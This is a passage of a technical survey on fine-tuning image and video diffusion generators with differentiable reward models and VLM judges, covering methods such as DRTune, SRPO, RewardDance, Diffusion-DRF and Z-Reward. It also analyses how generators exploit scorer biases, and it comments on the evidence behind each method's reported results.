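A simpler control worked better, which is to multiply the LoRA correction BA to each weight matrix W by a number α after training:

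W + α·BA

Setting α = 0 gives the original generator, and α = 1 gives the fully trained one. Values in between give a gradual transition, and changing α requires no further training. Clark and colleagues compared scaling by α with early stopping and with a penalty on differences between the noise estimates of the original and trained generators. Scaling worked best, and they used α = 0.75 for a generator trained on a mix of PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic predictor.

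The evidence for this ranking is weak because no people judged the images. The team trained on HPS v2 and counted a method as better if PickScore also rose. Both scorers are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model, so a flaw that raised both scores would have looked like an improvement.

### DiT-Air: stopping before the score does

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *DiT-Air* with a far more capable generator, an Apple system with about 6 billion parameters, including its text encoders. In the last stage of training, they used a method similar to DRaFT to raise the generator's HPS v2 score on the 2,000 prompts where it had scored lowest. They trained all of the generator's weights and passed the gradient through half of the 50 denoising steps.

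HPS v2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, so Chen and colleagues stopped training early. They say the final generator had fewer structural flaws and followed prompts better, but they don't explain how they decided when to stop. The score can't show when to stop, so someone has to look at the images or use a measure that doesn't share the scorer's flaws.

Chen and colleagues published only automatic measurements. PickScore rose from 21.5 to 22.1 during this stage. For the reason just given, that is weak evidence of improvement. GenEval, which is more independent because it uses an object detector, rose from 79.0 to 82.9. FID got worse, rising from 22.5 to 32.2, although they consider it less reliable after fine-tuning because the mix of images has changed.

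### Why the early steps matter

A more basic limitation is that a gradient confined to the late steps has little effect on an image's layout. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* with a reward for symmetry. The reward penalizes the difference between an image and its mirror image, divided by the spread of its pixel values so that a blank image can't get the best score. They added the CLIP score to keep the image tied to the prompt.

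Five versions of ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp ended with an asymmetry between 0.73 and 0.78, while the new method, DRTune, reduced it to 0.06. AlignProp failed even though its gradient often reaches the early steps, so reaching those steps isn't enough to reduce the asymmetry.

DRTune's main change is to block one path of the gradient. In the sampler's formula, x_t affects the next latent directly, through a_t·x_t, and indirectly, through the network's estimate ε(x_t). DRTune treats the network's input as a constant, which removes the indirect path. The backward step

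g_t = (a_t·I + b_t·∂ε/∂x_t)ᵀ g_{t−1}

then becomes

g_t = a_t·g_{t−1}

Every step now receives the same direction, g_0, multiplied by a known number instead of by the chain of matrices that made the gradient explode. Since the steps no longer depend on each other in the backward pass, DRTune can also train a few evenly spaced steps and skip the rest. Training about a tenth of them (5 out of 50) worked best.

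The blocked path carried real information. Changing an early latent also changes what the network does at every later step, and DRTune ignores this. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, give some theoretical support for a very similar shortcut, which keeps the gradient of one randomly chosen step. They prove that its error is at most

λρL / (1 − λ)

where ρ limits the size of the scorer's gradient and L limits how strongly the weights affect the samples. The number λ measures how slowly the latents settle when a program computes all the denoising steps in parallel and repeats until they stop changing. For λ = 0.1 the bound is 0.11ρL, and for λ = 0.5 it is ρL. In practice a few repeats are enough, so Dou and colleagues expect λ to be small. The shortcut needs about 90% less computation than full backpropagation. The bound only concerns how closely the shortcut follows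 the scorer's gradient, though, and says nothing about whether that gradient leads to better pictures.

For preference scorers, training the early steps as well made surprisingly little difference. With equal computing time, DRTune scored 40.6 on HPS v2.1 (multiplied by 100), and the best version of ReFL scored 39.4. On PickScore, they scored 0.2492 and 0.2491. Apparently, changing only the colour and texture, which late steps control, can raise these scores almost as much as changing the layout too.

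Wu and colleagues then used DRTune to train SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, on HPS v2.1. SDXL's images are 1,024 pixels wide, much larger than the scorer's input, so the team shifted each image by a few random pixels before shrinking it so that the scorer would sample different pixels over many updates. They also stopped training early to avoid reward hacking and scaled the LoRA correction to 0.7.

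Three people judged the results for each of 400 prompts. The new generator beat SDXL 69% of the time and beat Midjourney v5.2, a commercial generator, 37% of the time. Its lead over SDXL was smallest for photographs, which Wu and colleagues suspect reflects a bias in the scorer. This study comes closest to testing early stopping and weight scaling with human judges, but it included no version of the generator without them, so it can't show how much either one helped.

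### SRPO: one image, two wordings

Shen and colleagues tried to remove the scorer's bias from the training signal. They list some known biases: HPS v2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images, and ImageReward overexposure. A common remedy is to combine scorers with opposite biases, but they think this only balances one bias against another.

Their method has two parts. The first, Direct-Align, makes the early steps trainable in a different way from DRTune. It takes a clean image x_0 and adds known noise n, which gives x = α·x_0 + σ·n. It then removes most of the noise exactly and leaves only a small share, δ, for the network to estimate:

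x̂ = (x − δ·ε(x) − (σ − δ)·n) / α

At α = 0.1, ReFL's one-step prediction multiplies the network's errors by about ten. Direct-Align multiplies them by δ/α, which is only 0.5 if δ is 0.05, so the scorer receives a recognisable picture even at high noise levels. Direct-Align also gives late steps less weight because they are more prone to reward hacking.

The second part is Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO). It scores the same image under two versions of the prompt, p₁ and p₂, and rewards the difference. One version might begin with "Realistic photo" and the other with "CG Render", for example. For a CLIP-based scorer,

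R = s(x, p₁) − s(x, p₂) = T·⟨E_txt(p₁) − E_txt(p₂), E_img(x)⟩

To see what the subtraction removes, split the score as for CrossPairs into q(x), which ignores the prompt, and t(x, p), which depends on it. Then

R = t(x, p₁) − t(x, p₂)

and q has dropped out, along with its gradient. Here the cancellation serves to train a generator, and the scorer stays as it was. If a red tint adds one point under any wording, the generator gains nothing by adding it.

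A bias tied to the wording remains in the difference between the two scores. Suppose the scorer associates "photo" with film grain, so that grain adds a point under the first wording and nothing under the second. Grain then raises the difference by one point, so the generator learns to add it.

Errors in the image encoder also survive. Let M be the derivative of E_img(x) with respect to the image. The gradient of R is

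T·Mᵀ[E_txt(p₁) − E_txt(p₂)]

The subtraction changes only the text part and leaves M unchanged. The generator can still use a faint pattern that people don't notice if it moves the image vector towards "photo". Detail lost when the scorer shrinks the image still doesn't affect the score.

The subtraction can remove useful information too. If people prefer well-formed hands whatever the prompt, the scorer's knowledge of this sits largely in q and disappears with the red tint. The original prompt is part of both wordings, so much of the reward for following it probably cancels as well. Shen and colleagues also describe a weighted version,

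k·s(x, p₁) − (k − 1)·s(x, p₂) = s(x, p₁) + (k − 1)·R

which keeps one full copy of the ordinary score, including its bias. In their main version, the reward and the penalty act at different noise levels, so the cancellation is only approximate. It gave slightly better realism and texture than plain subtraction.

### What the raters preferred

Shen and colleagues tested these methods in the same experiment in which ReFL made FLUX.1-dev's images worse. The experiment used HPSv2.1 as the scorer and five annotators for each prompt. The last three columns give the percentage of images rated excellent.

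| Generator | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Direct-Align alone | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Direct-Align with SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

DRaFT-LV and Direct-Align raised the HPSv2.1 score, but people did not rate the resulting images as better. SRPO did not change the score, yet it more than quadrupled the share of images that people rated excellent for realism. A comparison based on HPSv2.1 would therefore have rated the SRPO-trained generator, the best of the group, as equal to the original.

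The last two rows also show human ratings with and without the subtraction, a comparison that weight scaling and early stopping lack. Direct-Align alone did worse than the original generator on all three ratings, so access to the early steps didn't help on its own.

The size of the gain calls for some caution because annotators rating realism were told to mark down oily surfaces, over-saturated colours and unnatural highlights. These are much the same faults that a contrast between photographs and computer graphics would target, and the competing methods had no such contrast to guide them. But adding words about realism to the prompts doesn't explain the result by itself. When Shen and colleagues did this with the original generator, its images still did clearly worse than SRPO's on 200 photographic prompts.

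The gain also depends on the scorer's training data and on the style word. SRPO improved the images much less when the scorer was plain CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences. "Painting", the most frequent style word in HPS v2's training data, gave the best results. "Cyberpunk" is much rarer there, and training towards it left grid-like patterns in the images. Raters mostly scored these images about the same as the original generator's.

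## RewardDance and Diffusion-DRF: taking the gradient from the judge itself

DRaFT and its successors train the generator with the gradient of a network that learned to imitate a judge. If the judge is a VLM whose weights are available, it can supply the gradient directly. The gradient comes from the probability the VLM gives to the word "yes", because its written verdict is not differentiable.

### From a written answer to a probability

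To answer a question about an image, a VLM first computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and only then does the program pick a token and print it. Everything before that last step varies smoothly with the pixels. If only "yes" and "no" count, with logits ℓ_yes and ℓ_no, then

P(yes) = σ(d), with d = ℓ_yes − ℓ_no

Suppose d is 1.5, which makes P(yes) 0.82. If a small change to the image raises d to 1.6, the written answer is still "yes" but P(yes) rises to 0.83, so only the probability has a gradient here.

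*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) used this probability to measure how well an image fits its prompt, taking P(yes) in answer to "Does this figure show…?" as the score. In its written answers to one set of questions, the VLM LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to 80% of those whose correct answer was "no", but its probabilities can still rank images when every answer is "yes". On pairs of images that people had rated for fit with the prompt, these probabilities reached an accuracy of 62.1% without any preference training, compared with 58.7% for ImageReward, 57.7% for PickScore and 49.8% for HPS v2.

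A generator can train on either P or its logarithm, and the two give different gradients:

∇P = P(1 − P)·∇d

∇ln P = (1 − P)·∇d

For an image that the judge scores at P = 0.01, the first factor is 0.0099 and the second is 0.99. Training on log P therefore gives the most weight to images with the lowest P, while training on P itself gives the most weight to images with P near 0.5. Both factors approach zero as P approaches 1.

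With such a gradient available, a separate surrogate is optional. Training the generator directly on the judge avoids imitation error, although the generator can still exploit the judge's own mistakes. This works only for VLMs with open weights, not for people or for commercial models that return only text. It also suits judges that answer immediately, because when a VLM reasons first, no gradient passes through the choice of each word in its reasoning.

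### RewardDance

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, took an intermediate route at ByteDance. (They are not the team behind HPS v2.) They fine-tuned VLMs on preference pairs, so the result is still a surrogate, but it answers in the VLM's own vocabulary instead of through a new output layer like HPSv3's. The scorer receives two images x₁ and x₂ for the same prompt y, plus an instruction i with criteria such as whether the objects, lettering and style match the prompt. The reward is the probability that it calls the second image better:

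r = P("yes" | x₁, x₂, y, i)

The training data also include written reasons from a more powerful VLM, SEED-VL 1.5. For generator training, the verdict comes before the reasons, so one pass through the scorer is enough.

The first image serves as a reference that the generator has to beat. To choose references, RewardDance generates up to 16 candidates per prompt and has the scorer compare them in pairs. ReFL then raises the probability that a new image beats the winners. The generator Seedream 3.0 scored 83.6 for fit with the prompt when the references were the two best of 16, and 80.6 when they were the two worst. Saturation may explain the difference, since the factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.0099 against a reference so weak that P is already 0.99.

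The main experiment varied the scorer's size from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. The first two rows of the table show preference accuracy in percent, on 2,500 held-out pairs from the team's own data and on more than 4,000 pairs from public datasets. The other rows show scores out of 100 from human evaluators, who checked whether images for 240 prompts contained the key elements. In the last row, the generator stays fixed and the scorer only selects among denoising paths.

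| | No scorer | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, own data | – | 64.7 | 69.4 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| Accuracy, public data | – | 69.1 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 80.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev, trained | 67.0 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seedream 3.0, trained | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| Seedream 3.0, selection | 74.1 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

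Larger scorers clearly helped Seedream. For FLUX, the 1B scorer gave more than half of the gain, and the further gains from larger scorers are small for a test with 240 prompts. GenEval's automatic scores also rose, from 0.66 to 0.75 for FLUX and from 0.69 to 0.79 for Seedream. Seedream's counting score rose from 0.67 to 0.88. ReFL usually trains late steps, which have little control over how many objects appear, so either the team trained earlier steps too or training the late steps also changed the earlier ones through the shared weights.

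Preference accuracy predicted these results poorly. On the team's own data, the 4B scorer was 4 points less accurate than the 2B scorer, yet Seedream scored 4.2 points higher when trained with the 4B scorer. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar data matters more. This explains the results better, but not fully, because the 4B and 8B scorers are equally accurate on public data and Seedream's scores after training with them still differ by 2.1 points.

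Switching to a yes-probability helped less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. In a comparison of 8B scorers, a conventional scorer with an output layer raised FLUX from 67.0 to 70.8. Using the yes-probability of a single image raised this to 71.6, and adding a reference image raised it to 73.0. For Seedream, the conventional scorer accounted for 6.6 of the 7.5 points gained. Training on written reasons added another 2 points for Seedream, from 81.6 to 83.6. The 8B score in the table is also 81.6, so if only the 26B scorer was trained on written reasons, its lead may come partly from them instead of its size.

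### Does a larger scorer resist hacking?

Wu and colleagues also say that their large scorers resolve reward hacking. Their evidence is the variance of the reward over windows of 1,000 training iterations, which shrank early with the 1B and 2B scorers but stayed high with the 26B scorer. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed into uniform, high-scoring images.

This is an indirect measure at best, because it describes the scorer's outputs rather than the images. The variance of a probability with average m also can't exceed m(1 − m), so the standard deviation can be as high as 0.5 when the average is 0.5, but only 0.22 when the average is 0.95. Variance will therefore fall whenever a generator gets high scores from a lenient scorer, whether or not the images deserve them. A generator that got undeserved high scores from a strict scorer on half of its prompts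 would show high variance throughout. The paper also compares a yes-probability with the unbounded output of a conventional scorer, which is in different units.

People who judged the finished images found that larger scorers led to a better fit with the prompt. People also compared videos from ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 before and after training. The share of "better" verdicts exceeded the share of "worse" verdicts by 28 percentage points with the 1B scorer and 49 points with the 26B scorer. So the larger scorers' gains were real. But the image evaluators checked only the prompt's key elements, and would not have recorded faults such as oily surfaces or excess saturation. The paper doesn't report a direct test of hacking, in which people would rate images from several points in training to see whether their ratings stop rising while the score continues to rise.

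### Diffusion-DRF: no preference training

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) leaves the judge unchanged. The generator is Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the judge is the standard Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the simplest version, the program asks whether a generated video v matches its prompt c and uses the log-probability of the answer as the reward:

R = ln p(yes | v, c)

It then backpropagates through the judge, the decoder and the last K denoising steps, as in DRaFT:

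∇_θ R = (∂R/∂v) · (∂v/∂z₀) · Σ_{k=1}^{K} ∂z_{k−1}/∂θ

Here z₀ is the finished latent and θ stands for the generator's weights. The program treats z_K, the latent at the start of the last K steps, as a constant. The main experiments use 25 steps with K = 4.

A single overall question doesn't identify specific errors, such as a missing person or an object that moves wrongly, and superficial changes may be enough to raise the score for "yes". The full method therefore asks many questions. A language model splits each caption into elements such as objects, actions and colours, and turns them into yes-or-no questions. Other questions cover physics and visual quality, and for these the judge also sees a real video with the same caption. The training set has 5,077 captions and 24,252 questions.

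Each question comes with a stored answer and a short explanation, which the VLM wrote in advance. During training, the judge writes nothing. The program feeds it the stored text and measures how probable each token is, given the generated video:

loss = −(1/M) · Σ_i Σ_t ln p(y_{i,t} | context_i, y_{i,<t})

where y_{i,t} is token t of the stored text for question i, the context holds the question and the videos, and M is the total number of tokens. Because the program never picks a token, the explanation can carry a gradient too.

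The table gives overall scores on VBench-2.0, an automatic test of video generators. VideoAlign is a scorer trained on human preferences between videos.

| Training signal | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|
| None (original Wan2.1) | 52.99 |
| PickScore | 49.62 |
| VideoAlign | 53.55 |
| One question | 53.70 |
| Many questions, no explanations | 53.30 |
| Many questions, no real videos | 53.15 |
| Many questions, mismatched real videos | 53.06 |
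| Full method | 55.38 |

The full method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 across three runs, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The method also made the videos more varied, raising VBench's diversity score from 58.6 to 64.4, while training with PickScore lowered it to 29.5.

The middle rows complicate the case for an untrained judge, because the full set of questions and explanations brought no measurable improvement without matching real videos. Training directly on the real videos gave only 53.42, so the generator wasn't simply copying them. The judge's verdicts on physics and quality apparently became useful only when it was given a correct example alongside the generated video. The method doesn't require collecting preferences, but it does require a captioned real video for every training prompt.

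Sixteen people also compared videos from the full method and the original generator on 200 prompts. They preferred the full method in 29% of comparisons and the original generator in 17%, and called the rest ties. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5 to 19 percentage points. They judged only fidelity to the prompt, so only automatic scores support the gains in physics and visual quality. The human evaluation did not include a comparison with VideoAlign.

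The paper also directly measures where in a clip the reward gradient is concentrated, which is rarer. The team inserted blur, noise or frozen frames into 200 clips, damaging about 10% of each clip's volume. The full method put 25% of the gradient's total size inside the damaged regions, 2.5 times as much as an evenly spread gradient would. With yes-or-no answers alone, the ratio was 1.3. This shows that the richer signal finds defects better, but it doesn't show that following the gradient would repair them, because a gradient can be concentrated in the right place and have the wrong sign.

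### What skipping the surrogate costs

The most obvious drawback is memory use. Diffusion-DRF used 75 gigabytes on each of 16 GPUs, even with a lighter decoder and only 10 of each video's 49 frames shown to the judge. Cutting K from 4 to 1 reduced this to 56 gigabytes but lowered the VBench-2.0 score to 53.16. Showing the judge only two frames lowered the score to 50.83, below the original generator's score. However, training on VideoAlign took 72 gigabytes and almost the same time per step, so most of this memory and time would be needed with any large network in the chain, and only a much smaller surrogate would avoid it.

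The wording of the question also matters. Kumari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs*, trained an image editor on a frozen VLM's answers. For object removal, asking whether the object was in the image worked better than asking whether the edit had succeeded. Comparing only the "yes" and "no" logits also worked better than using probabilities over the whole vocabulary. In robotics, *TOPReward* (2026) found that "True" separated successes from failures better than other answers, and that wrapping the question in the VLM's usual chat format could make the scores much worse. Diffusion-DRF is also sensitive to the wording of the answer. It rewards one stored wording of each explanation, so a good video that calls for different words loses reward. A surrogate trained on a VLM's verdicts still depends on how the original question was worded,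 but developers can test that question before they train on the answers.

A generator can also exploit a frozen judge. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) updates an image generator with a frozen VLM's gradient. To control the thickness of lines in a cartoon, the program drew a red line of the desired width on the picture and asked the VLM whether the cartoon's lines matched it. Sometimes the generator also turned the cartoon's lines red.

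The damage was far worse in Kumari and colleagues' experiments. They normally train their editor on two losses, one based on the VLM's answers and one that keeps the output close to what the original image generator would produce. The editor scored 6.10 out of 10 in GPT-4o's ratings with both losses and 4.93 without the VLM loss. With the VLM loss alone, it scored 1.93, as the images became unrealistic and training eventually diverged. The VLM's answers were useful for judging whether the edit had happened, but they did not keep the images realistic. Diffusion-DRF lasted longer without a loss tying it to the original generator, but it too collapsed after about 3,000 steps.

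The same weakness limits what a frozen VLM can replace. In Su and colleagues' tests, untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B was far better than HPSv3 at judging whether a caption was true of an image, but clearly worse at predicting which image people prefer. A developer can therefore reasonably use the VLM directly to score whether a picture contains four wolves, but still needs a network trained on human preferences to score which picture people would choose.

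## Z-Reward: compressing a reasoning judge into a one-token scorer

A VLM trained to reason before it scores can judge images better than one that answers immediately. But no gradient passes through its written reasoning, and each verdict takes hundreds of tokens. Jin and colleagues, from Alibaba's Z-Image team, published Z-Reward in June 2026 to address both problems. A large VLM (the teacher) learns to reason and score, and a smaller one (the student) then learns to give the teacher's scores immediately. They tested both on the same images, which shows how much of the teacher's judging ability the student retains.

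### Scores on a fixed scale

Z-Reward learns from scores instead of choices between images. Annotators rate each image from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on four qualities: fit with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. The rubric bases these scores on visible errors. A 4 allows one or two subtle defects, while a 3 means noticeable errors in the main subject or an obvious loss of quality.

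Annotators score a new image by finding the rubric's example images that it most resembles. If images for the same prompt share a whole-number level but visibly differ, annotators adjust their scores up or down by half a point. The full rubric is too long to include in every VLM query, so the teacher and the student both have to learn the scale from scored images.

Most training images have a single human score, but several people scored each test image. Jin and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest of those scores before combining the rest.

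### Training the teacher

The teacher is Qwen3.5-27B, a VLM with 27 billion parameters. It receives the prompt, the image and the name of one quality, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a probability q(s) to each possible score s. Z-Reward uses the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

μ = Σ_s s · q(s)

Suppose the teacher gives image A a 40% chance of a 3.5 and a 60% chance of a 4, and image B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 4.5. The most likely score is 4 in both cases, so the teacher would print "4" twice. The expected scores are different:

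A: 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.8

B: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 4.2

These probabilities express the teacher's own uncertainty. They don't measure disagreement among annotators, because most training images have only one human score.

Training uses a group-based policy-gradient method. The teacher writes several outputs for the same image, and each earns a reward of

1 − |μ − h| / 4

where h is the human score and 4 is the width of the scale. Jin and colleagues also tried computing the reward from the printed score, which gave lower accuracy, since outputs that differ only before rounding then earn the same reward.

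With this reward alone, the teacher reached a preference accuracy of 86.0%. Jin and colleagues then added losses that act directly on the probabilities. One of them raises the probability of the human score. Another takes two images a and b for the same prompt and penalises the teacher if its gap between them differs from the human gap:

gap loss = |(μ_a − μ_b) − (h_a − h_b)| / 4

These additions, together with a matching reward for correct gaps, raised the accuracy to 89.6%.

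The gap loss replaces the Bradley–Terry loss. If people gave two images a 4.5 and a 4, and the teacher gives them 4.4 and 3.7, the teacher's gap is 0.2 too wide, so the gap loss pulls the scores together. The Bradley–Terry loss falls as the gap widens, from 0.40 for the teacher's scores to 0.02 if the teacher gave the images a 5 and a 1. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer with a Bradley–Terry-type reward and found that the scores of preferred images kept rising and those of rejected images kept falling, even for pairs already in the right order.

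### Copying the verdict without the reasoning

The student is Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters. For each training image, the teacher reasons and produces its probabilities q_T(s). The student sees the same prompt and image but none of the reasoning, and has to predict those probabilities. Its loss is the KL divergence between the two:

loss = Σ_s q_T(s) · ln[ q_T(s) / q(s) ]

This gives the student more information than a human label would. The label for image A might be just "4", while the teacher's probabilities also show that 3.5 was nearly as plausible.

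The student's reward gradient depends on this spread. A distribution with nearly all its weight on one score gives the generator almost no gradient, just as a yes-probability close to 1 does.

Reasoning tends to remove the spread in a judge's answer probabilities. *DEPICT* (2026), which scores how well images fit their prompts, tested Qwen3.5-27B, the model that Z-Reward's teacher starts from. Letting it reason pushed its answer probabilities towards 0 or 1 and produced ties when it ranked many images. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found the same narrowing in language models that judge text. The models' expected scores were more accurate than their most likely scores in 92 of 120 comparisons, but reasoning first often cancelled this advantage.

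Distillation should restore some of the spread. The teacher may score the same image differently each time it reasons about it. In one attempt it might mention a slightly bent finger and give a 90% chance of a 3.5 and a 10% chance of a 4. In another it might not mention the finger and reverse the two probabilities. The student gets the same input in both cases, so its average loss is lowest when it predicts the average of the teacher's distributions, here 50% for each score. This follows from the loss, but Jin and colleagues don't measure how large the effect is. The averaging would give the student a smoother score than any single attempt by the teacher, and a more useful gradient.

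### How much of the judge survived

The table gives the correlation with human scores and the preference accuracy in percent. "Clear pairs" are pairs whose human scores differ by more than half a point.

| Scorer | Reasons first | Correlation | All pairs | Clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, untrained | no | 0.630 | 74.4 | 95.4 |
| 27B, fine-tuned on human scores | no | 0.646 | 81.4 | 96.4 |
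| 27B, policy gradient only | yes | 0.720 | 86.0 | 98.3 |
| 27B teacher | yes | 0.762 | 89.6 | 98.9 |
| 9B, untrained | no | 0.341 | 65.6 | 75.0 |
| 9B, fine-tuned on human scores | no | 0.530 | 74.6 | 84.0 |
| 9B, trained like the teacher | yes | 0.634 | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| 9B, copying the teacher's reasoning | yes | – | 83.1 | 96.4 |
| 9B student | no | 0.739 | 88.6 | 98.0 |

The student is a third of the teacher's size and only about one point less accurate. The fairest baseline for measuring its gain is the same 9B model fine-tuned on human scores. The teacher is 15.0 points more accurate than that baseline, and the student recovers 14.1 of those points, or 94%. Measured by correlation, the student recovers 90% of the gap.

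Writing one token instead of about 750 doesn't cut computation by a factor of 750, because every scorer still has to process the prompt and image, which Jin and colleagues estimate at about 1,000 tokens. But a model can process those tokens in parallel, while it has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

### Why copying the reasoning worked less well

The 83.1% in the table comes from on-policy distillation, a common way to teach a small model to reason like a large one. The 9B model generates its own reasoning and score, and the teacher rates each token by the probability it assigns to that token given the ones before it.

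According to Jin and colleagues, this happens because the teacher can only respond to reasoning that the smaller model produces. If the 9B model overlooks a sixth finger and starts praising the hand, the teacher rates how well each word continues that text, which is a poor way to teach the model to count fingers. Using human scores instead to train the 9B model to reason brought it to 84.0%, almost the same level, so its own reasoning ability may be what limits it.

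The loss may also be part of the reason. It averages over all tokens, so in a 750-token output, a single score token has about 0.13% of the weight. The student's loss, by contrast, depends only on the score.

Copying reasoning can work, though. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) told a 32B VLM which images people had chosen and had it explain the choices. They kept only the explanations from which the VLM could work out the human choice, about 72% of them, and trained an 8B VLM to write such explanations without being told the choice. On the text-to-image part of MMRB2, the 8B model scored 64.2%, about the same as the 32B model's 64.1%. Training the 8B model on the 32B model's ordinary outputs instead gave only 57.4%, below the 59.4% it scored without training. The quality of the reasoning therefore matters a great deal, and Jin and colleagues tried only one way of copying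 it.

### Did the reasoning matter at all?

Z-Reward's results don't show how much the reasoning contributed. The teacher differs from the 27B model fine-tuned on human scores in its losses as well as its reasoning. Z-Reward doesn't test a 27B model with the teacher's losses but no reasoning, or a student distilled from a 27B model that doesn't reason. Such a student might also do well, because a trained model's probabilities are probably less noisy than single human scores. Distillation also needs no human labels, so the student could have trained on more images than the fine-tuned 9B model. If it did, that would account for part of its lead.

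Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's score is sometimes only weakly tied to its reasoning, though they believe this happens in a minority of cases. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this connection on a related task, rating the technical quality of images without a prompt. They used reinforcement learning to train VLMs to reason before scoring. They then replaced a model's reasoning about an image with either its reasoning about a different image or meaningless filler of the same length, and had it score the original image. The table shows the rank correlation with human scores on a set of artificially degraded images.

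| Model | Own reasoning | Reasoning about another image | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.651 |
| 7B, trained | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.893 |
| 32B, trained | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.806 |

Replacing the reasoning with filler did almost no harm, so these models could get nearly all of the score from the image alone. If the same is true of Z-Reward's teacher, that would help explain why the student can predict the score without the reasoning text. The reasoning may still have helped during training, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

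This may not apply to Z-Reward. The wrong reasoning misled the trained 32B model far more than the 7B one, and Z-Reward's teacher is closer in size to the 32B model. Checking an image against a prompt with several objects and positions probably also takes more reasoning than recognising blur.

Li and colleagues also show that a model can learn a shortcut when training rewards only the final score. They added a neutral sentence to the instructions, repeating it eight times for most good images and including it once for most bad ones. After training, a 7B model had a correlation of 0.891 when the test images followed the same pattern, but 0.594 when they reversed it. A teacher trained on scores could pick up similar shortcuts from its data, and a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities would learn them too.

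### Training a generator on the student

Jin and colleagues then used the student to train a version of Z-Image, their team's own generator, with a form of ReFL that also covers earlier denoising steps. The reward combined the expected scores for all four qualities, and the gradient passed through the student into the generator.

Over 10,000 training iterations, all four scores rose on held-out prompts. Realism and aesthetics improved quickly at first, while fit with the prompt and physical plausibility rose more gradually. As with earlier scorers, appearance seems easier to change than content.

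Annotators compared images for 400 prompts without knowing which generator made each one. They preferred the new generator's images 41.3 percentage points more often than the other generator's. The paper doesn't report the number of ties, so the new generator could have won anywhere from 41% of comparisons with no losses to 71% with 29% losses. If each prompt received one verdict, the 95% margin of error would be at most 9 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

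It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to Z-Reward's accuracy. Jin and colleagues didn't train the generator on any other scorer, so there is no comparison with HPSv3 or even with the 9B model fine-tuned on human scores. They tested RewardDance's training method only for accuracy, where it brought the 9B model to 78.2%. In RewardDance's own experiments, preference accuracy poorly predicted how well a scorer trained a generator, so the student's 14-point lead over the fine-tuned model may correspond to a much smaller or larger difference in image quality.

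The accuracy figures also come from the Z-Reward team's internal test set, which makes them hard to compare with those of other scorers. The team says on its project page that copyright reasons currently prevent it from releasing the source code.

### Joint Reward Modeling: critiques for training only

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, published in February, found another way to use written analysis without paying for it at scoring time. Their scorer judges edited images, given the original image and the editing instruction. It is an 8B VLM with two outputs, one for a score and one for text. GPT-5 wrote critiques for 200,000 training examples, and the scorer learned to rank images and write the critiques at the same time:

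total loss = 0.3 · ranking loss + 0.7 · text loss

At scoring time, only the score output runs. Unlike Z-Reward's student, this scorer learns from the text, but its score does not depend on any text it generates.

Yang and colleagues also varied the text while keeping the images and human preferences the same. The table shows percent accuracy on two tests of editing scorers.

| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2, editing |
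|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques of the wrong examples | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Critiques written without the human score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Critiques written with the human score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

The critiques help because their content is specific to each image; shuffling them makes the scorer much worse than using no text. But neutral captions alone provide about half of the gain, so some of the benefit comes from just describing the images. GPT-5, which wrote the critiques, scored 75.5% and 61.9% on the two tests. The scorer can do better than GPT-5 because it also learns from human preferences.

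They also tested whether the added accuracy helps a generator, which Jin and colleagues did not. They trained the image editor OmniGen2 with Flow-GRPO on the scorer with and without critiques. On GEdit-Bench, OmniGen2 started at 6.42 and gained 1.00 with critiques and 0.82 without. On ImageEdit-Bench, it started at 3.44 and gained 0.50 with critiques and 0.23 without. Both benchmarks score the edits automatically. Flow-GRPO uses only the score's value, so the experiment doesn't test the scorer's gradient.

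### Keeping the reasoning at scoring time

Bai and colleagues' Thinking Reward Model starts from the same model as Z-Reward's student, Qwen3.5-9B, but reasons before giving a score. It first writes a checklist for each image and prompt, typically with 8 to 14 points. It then answers each point with yes or no, summarises the results, and prints a score from 0 to 10. The idea is that a poster and a portrait need different checks, which a fixed set of criteria may miss.

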